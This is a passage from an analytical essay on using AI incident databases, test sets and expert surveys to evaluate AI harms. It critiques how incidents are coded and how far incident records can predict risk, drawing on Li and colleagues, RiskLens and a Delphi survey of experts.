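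News reports also reveal little about what went wrong inside a model. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used automated text analysis on 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had found the rest. An outsider can see that a chatbot said something unsuitable to a child, but usually can't see why. Coding each incident by the failure closest to the harm also makes model defects harder to find, because that failure is often a person's or a school's, even if a model defect came first.

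The result also depends on how failures are categorized. The study counts violations of a setting's norms as deployment failures. Li and colleagues place a similarly named category, which they define somewhat differently, under development and evaluation. Moving the 398 incidents in the same way would raise the share of model failures from 15% to 45% and cut that of deployment failures from 59% to 29%.

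One of the study's own examples shows that the distinction is unclear. Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the study calls primarily a norm violation rather than a model defect. But the study's source for this example is a *Washington Post* article about tests of the chatbot, so testing was able to find the problem.

Even a perfect count of failures would not show whether tests work. Suppose a set of products has 1,000 model defects and 200 deployment problems before release. If tests catch 90% of the model defects and none of the deployment problems, 100 model defects and 200 deployment problems remain. Two-thirds of the remaining problems are deployment problems, partly because the tests caught so many model defects.

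The worked cases support the narrower conclusion that tests will miss some serious harms if they cover only one reply, or only the effects on the person using the system. Developers can test conversations that last for weeks and check what an image tool does with a photo of a real person. Such tests would not have helped in Almendralejo, because the app there did what it was built to do.

### Comparing the results with 499 generative-AI incidents

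Li and colleagues' study of 499 incidents found a similar pattern. They took cases from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly. Use-related failures appeared in 301 incidents, development and evaluation failures in 118, design failures in 112 and release failures in nine. (An incident could have several.)

The child study drew on the same two databases and modelled its approach on Li and colleagues' work, so it isn't independent confirmation. Their detailed findings also differ a good deal. Malicious use appears in 40% of Li and colleagues' incidents but is the main failure in only 17% of the child study's incidents.

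Allowing more than one failure to be recorded per incident seems better for an evaluator who wants to improve tests. When lawyers submitted court documents containing false information from a chatbot, Li and colleagues recorded both that the chatbot had made up the information and that the lawyers had failed to check it, because the harm depended on both. If only one failure could be recorded, an evaluator would lose either the reason to test the model or the reason to train the lawyers.

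Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. For users, the most common failure was *hallucination*, in which a model presents false claims as fact. Accuracy tests therefore mostly protect users, so a developer that runs only accuracy tests will miss much of the harm to everyone else.

In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues "caused" most incidents. In the published version, they changed this to "associated with" and called the analysis strictly correlative. The later wording is safer because news reports rarely show whether a better model would have prevented the harm.

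### Using old incidents to assess a new product

Evaluators can also use incidents before release, by working out which conditions made a past failure possible and checking whether the new product shares them. Suppose a hospital wants to scan 2,000 visitors a day with a weapons detector like the one at the school, and the detector wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000. That makes 73 false alarms a year, and retraining the detector to recognise bags of chips would prevent very few of them. If every alarm brings armed police, the hospital will repeat the school's incident about once every five days. If a guard checks each alarm first and catches 95% of the errors, about four false alarms a year will reach the police.

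In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that searches for relevant incidents automatically. It scores 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC by how closely their wording resembles a product's description and by whether eight features match, including the type of technology, the field of use and the scale. For a digital wallet, it suggested a case in which Character AI users could see other people's private conversations, while a search based on wording alone suggested a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator.

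GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the system's suggestions to those of the wording search in 86% of comparisons. But the system was trained on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so this result partly reflects GPT-4o's consistency with its own ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. Twenty-one people then tried the system and felt that their risk assessments had improved, but there was no control group. They also wanted it to cover existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and local law, and Tang and colleagues added these and other features.

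The study didn't test whether the suggested incidents resemble what later goes wrong. To find out, researchers could take products launched in 2024 and see whether the system would have picked out the kinds of harm those products had caused by 2026.

Testing only for past failures is risky even when the product is the same. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, while simulations based on a random sample of ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. The prompts about extremism produced no failures in any of four successive models, yet the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

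Developers should keep testing for old failures, because they can return. But they should also test on a random sample of recent use and search the results for problems that nobody has named. They can also check their tests against newer incidents by building the tests from one year's incidents and counting how many of the next year's those tests would have caught.

### Expert rankings and incident records

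Developers and governments often rely on experts to assess harms that have not happened yet. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The five they considered most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

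The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The most common harms among Li and colleagues' 499 incidents were impersonation or identity theft (108) and political manipulation (95). Only 9 incidents involved physical harm, and only 11 involved cyberattacks. Of the experts' top five, only false information was also prominent in the incidents.

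The experts could still be right despite this mismatch, because they estimated how bad things could get in the future, while the records cover what has already happened and reached the press. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 4.7% a year, and a three-year record would contain no such catastrophe 86% of the time.

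Some of the risks can't appear in the records under their own names. If competition leads a company to skip a safety test, the database will list only what went wrong with the product. Power centralises gradually, so there is no obvious date on which to record it.

There are other reasons to be careful with the experts' numbers. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 89%. Because the risks overlap, the experts' answers imply a lower figure, though no lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. Two experts could give the same probability while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, if one imagined a $100 billion cyberattack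 and the other imagined a million deaths.

The experts would be easier to check if surveys also asked them for forecasts that incidents can test within a year or two, such as the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks costing more than $10 million. Good forecasts of such attacks would be only a modest reason to trust the same experts more about catastrophes, because skill at predicting common events may not carry over to rare ones.
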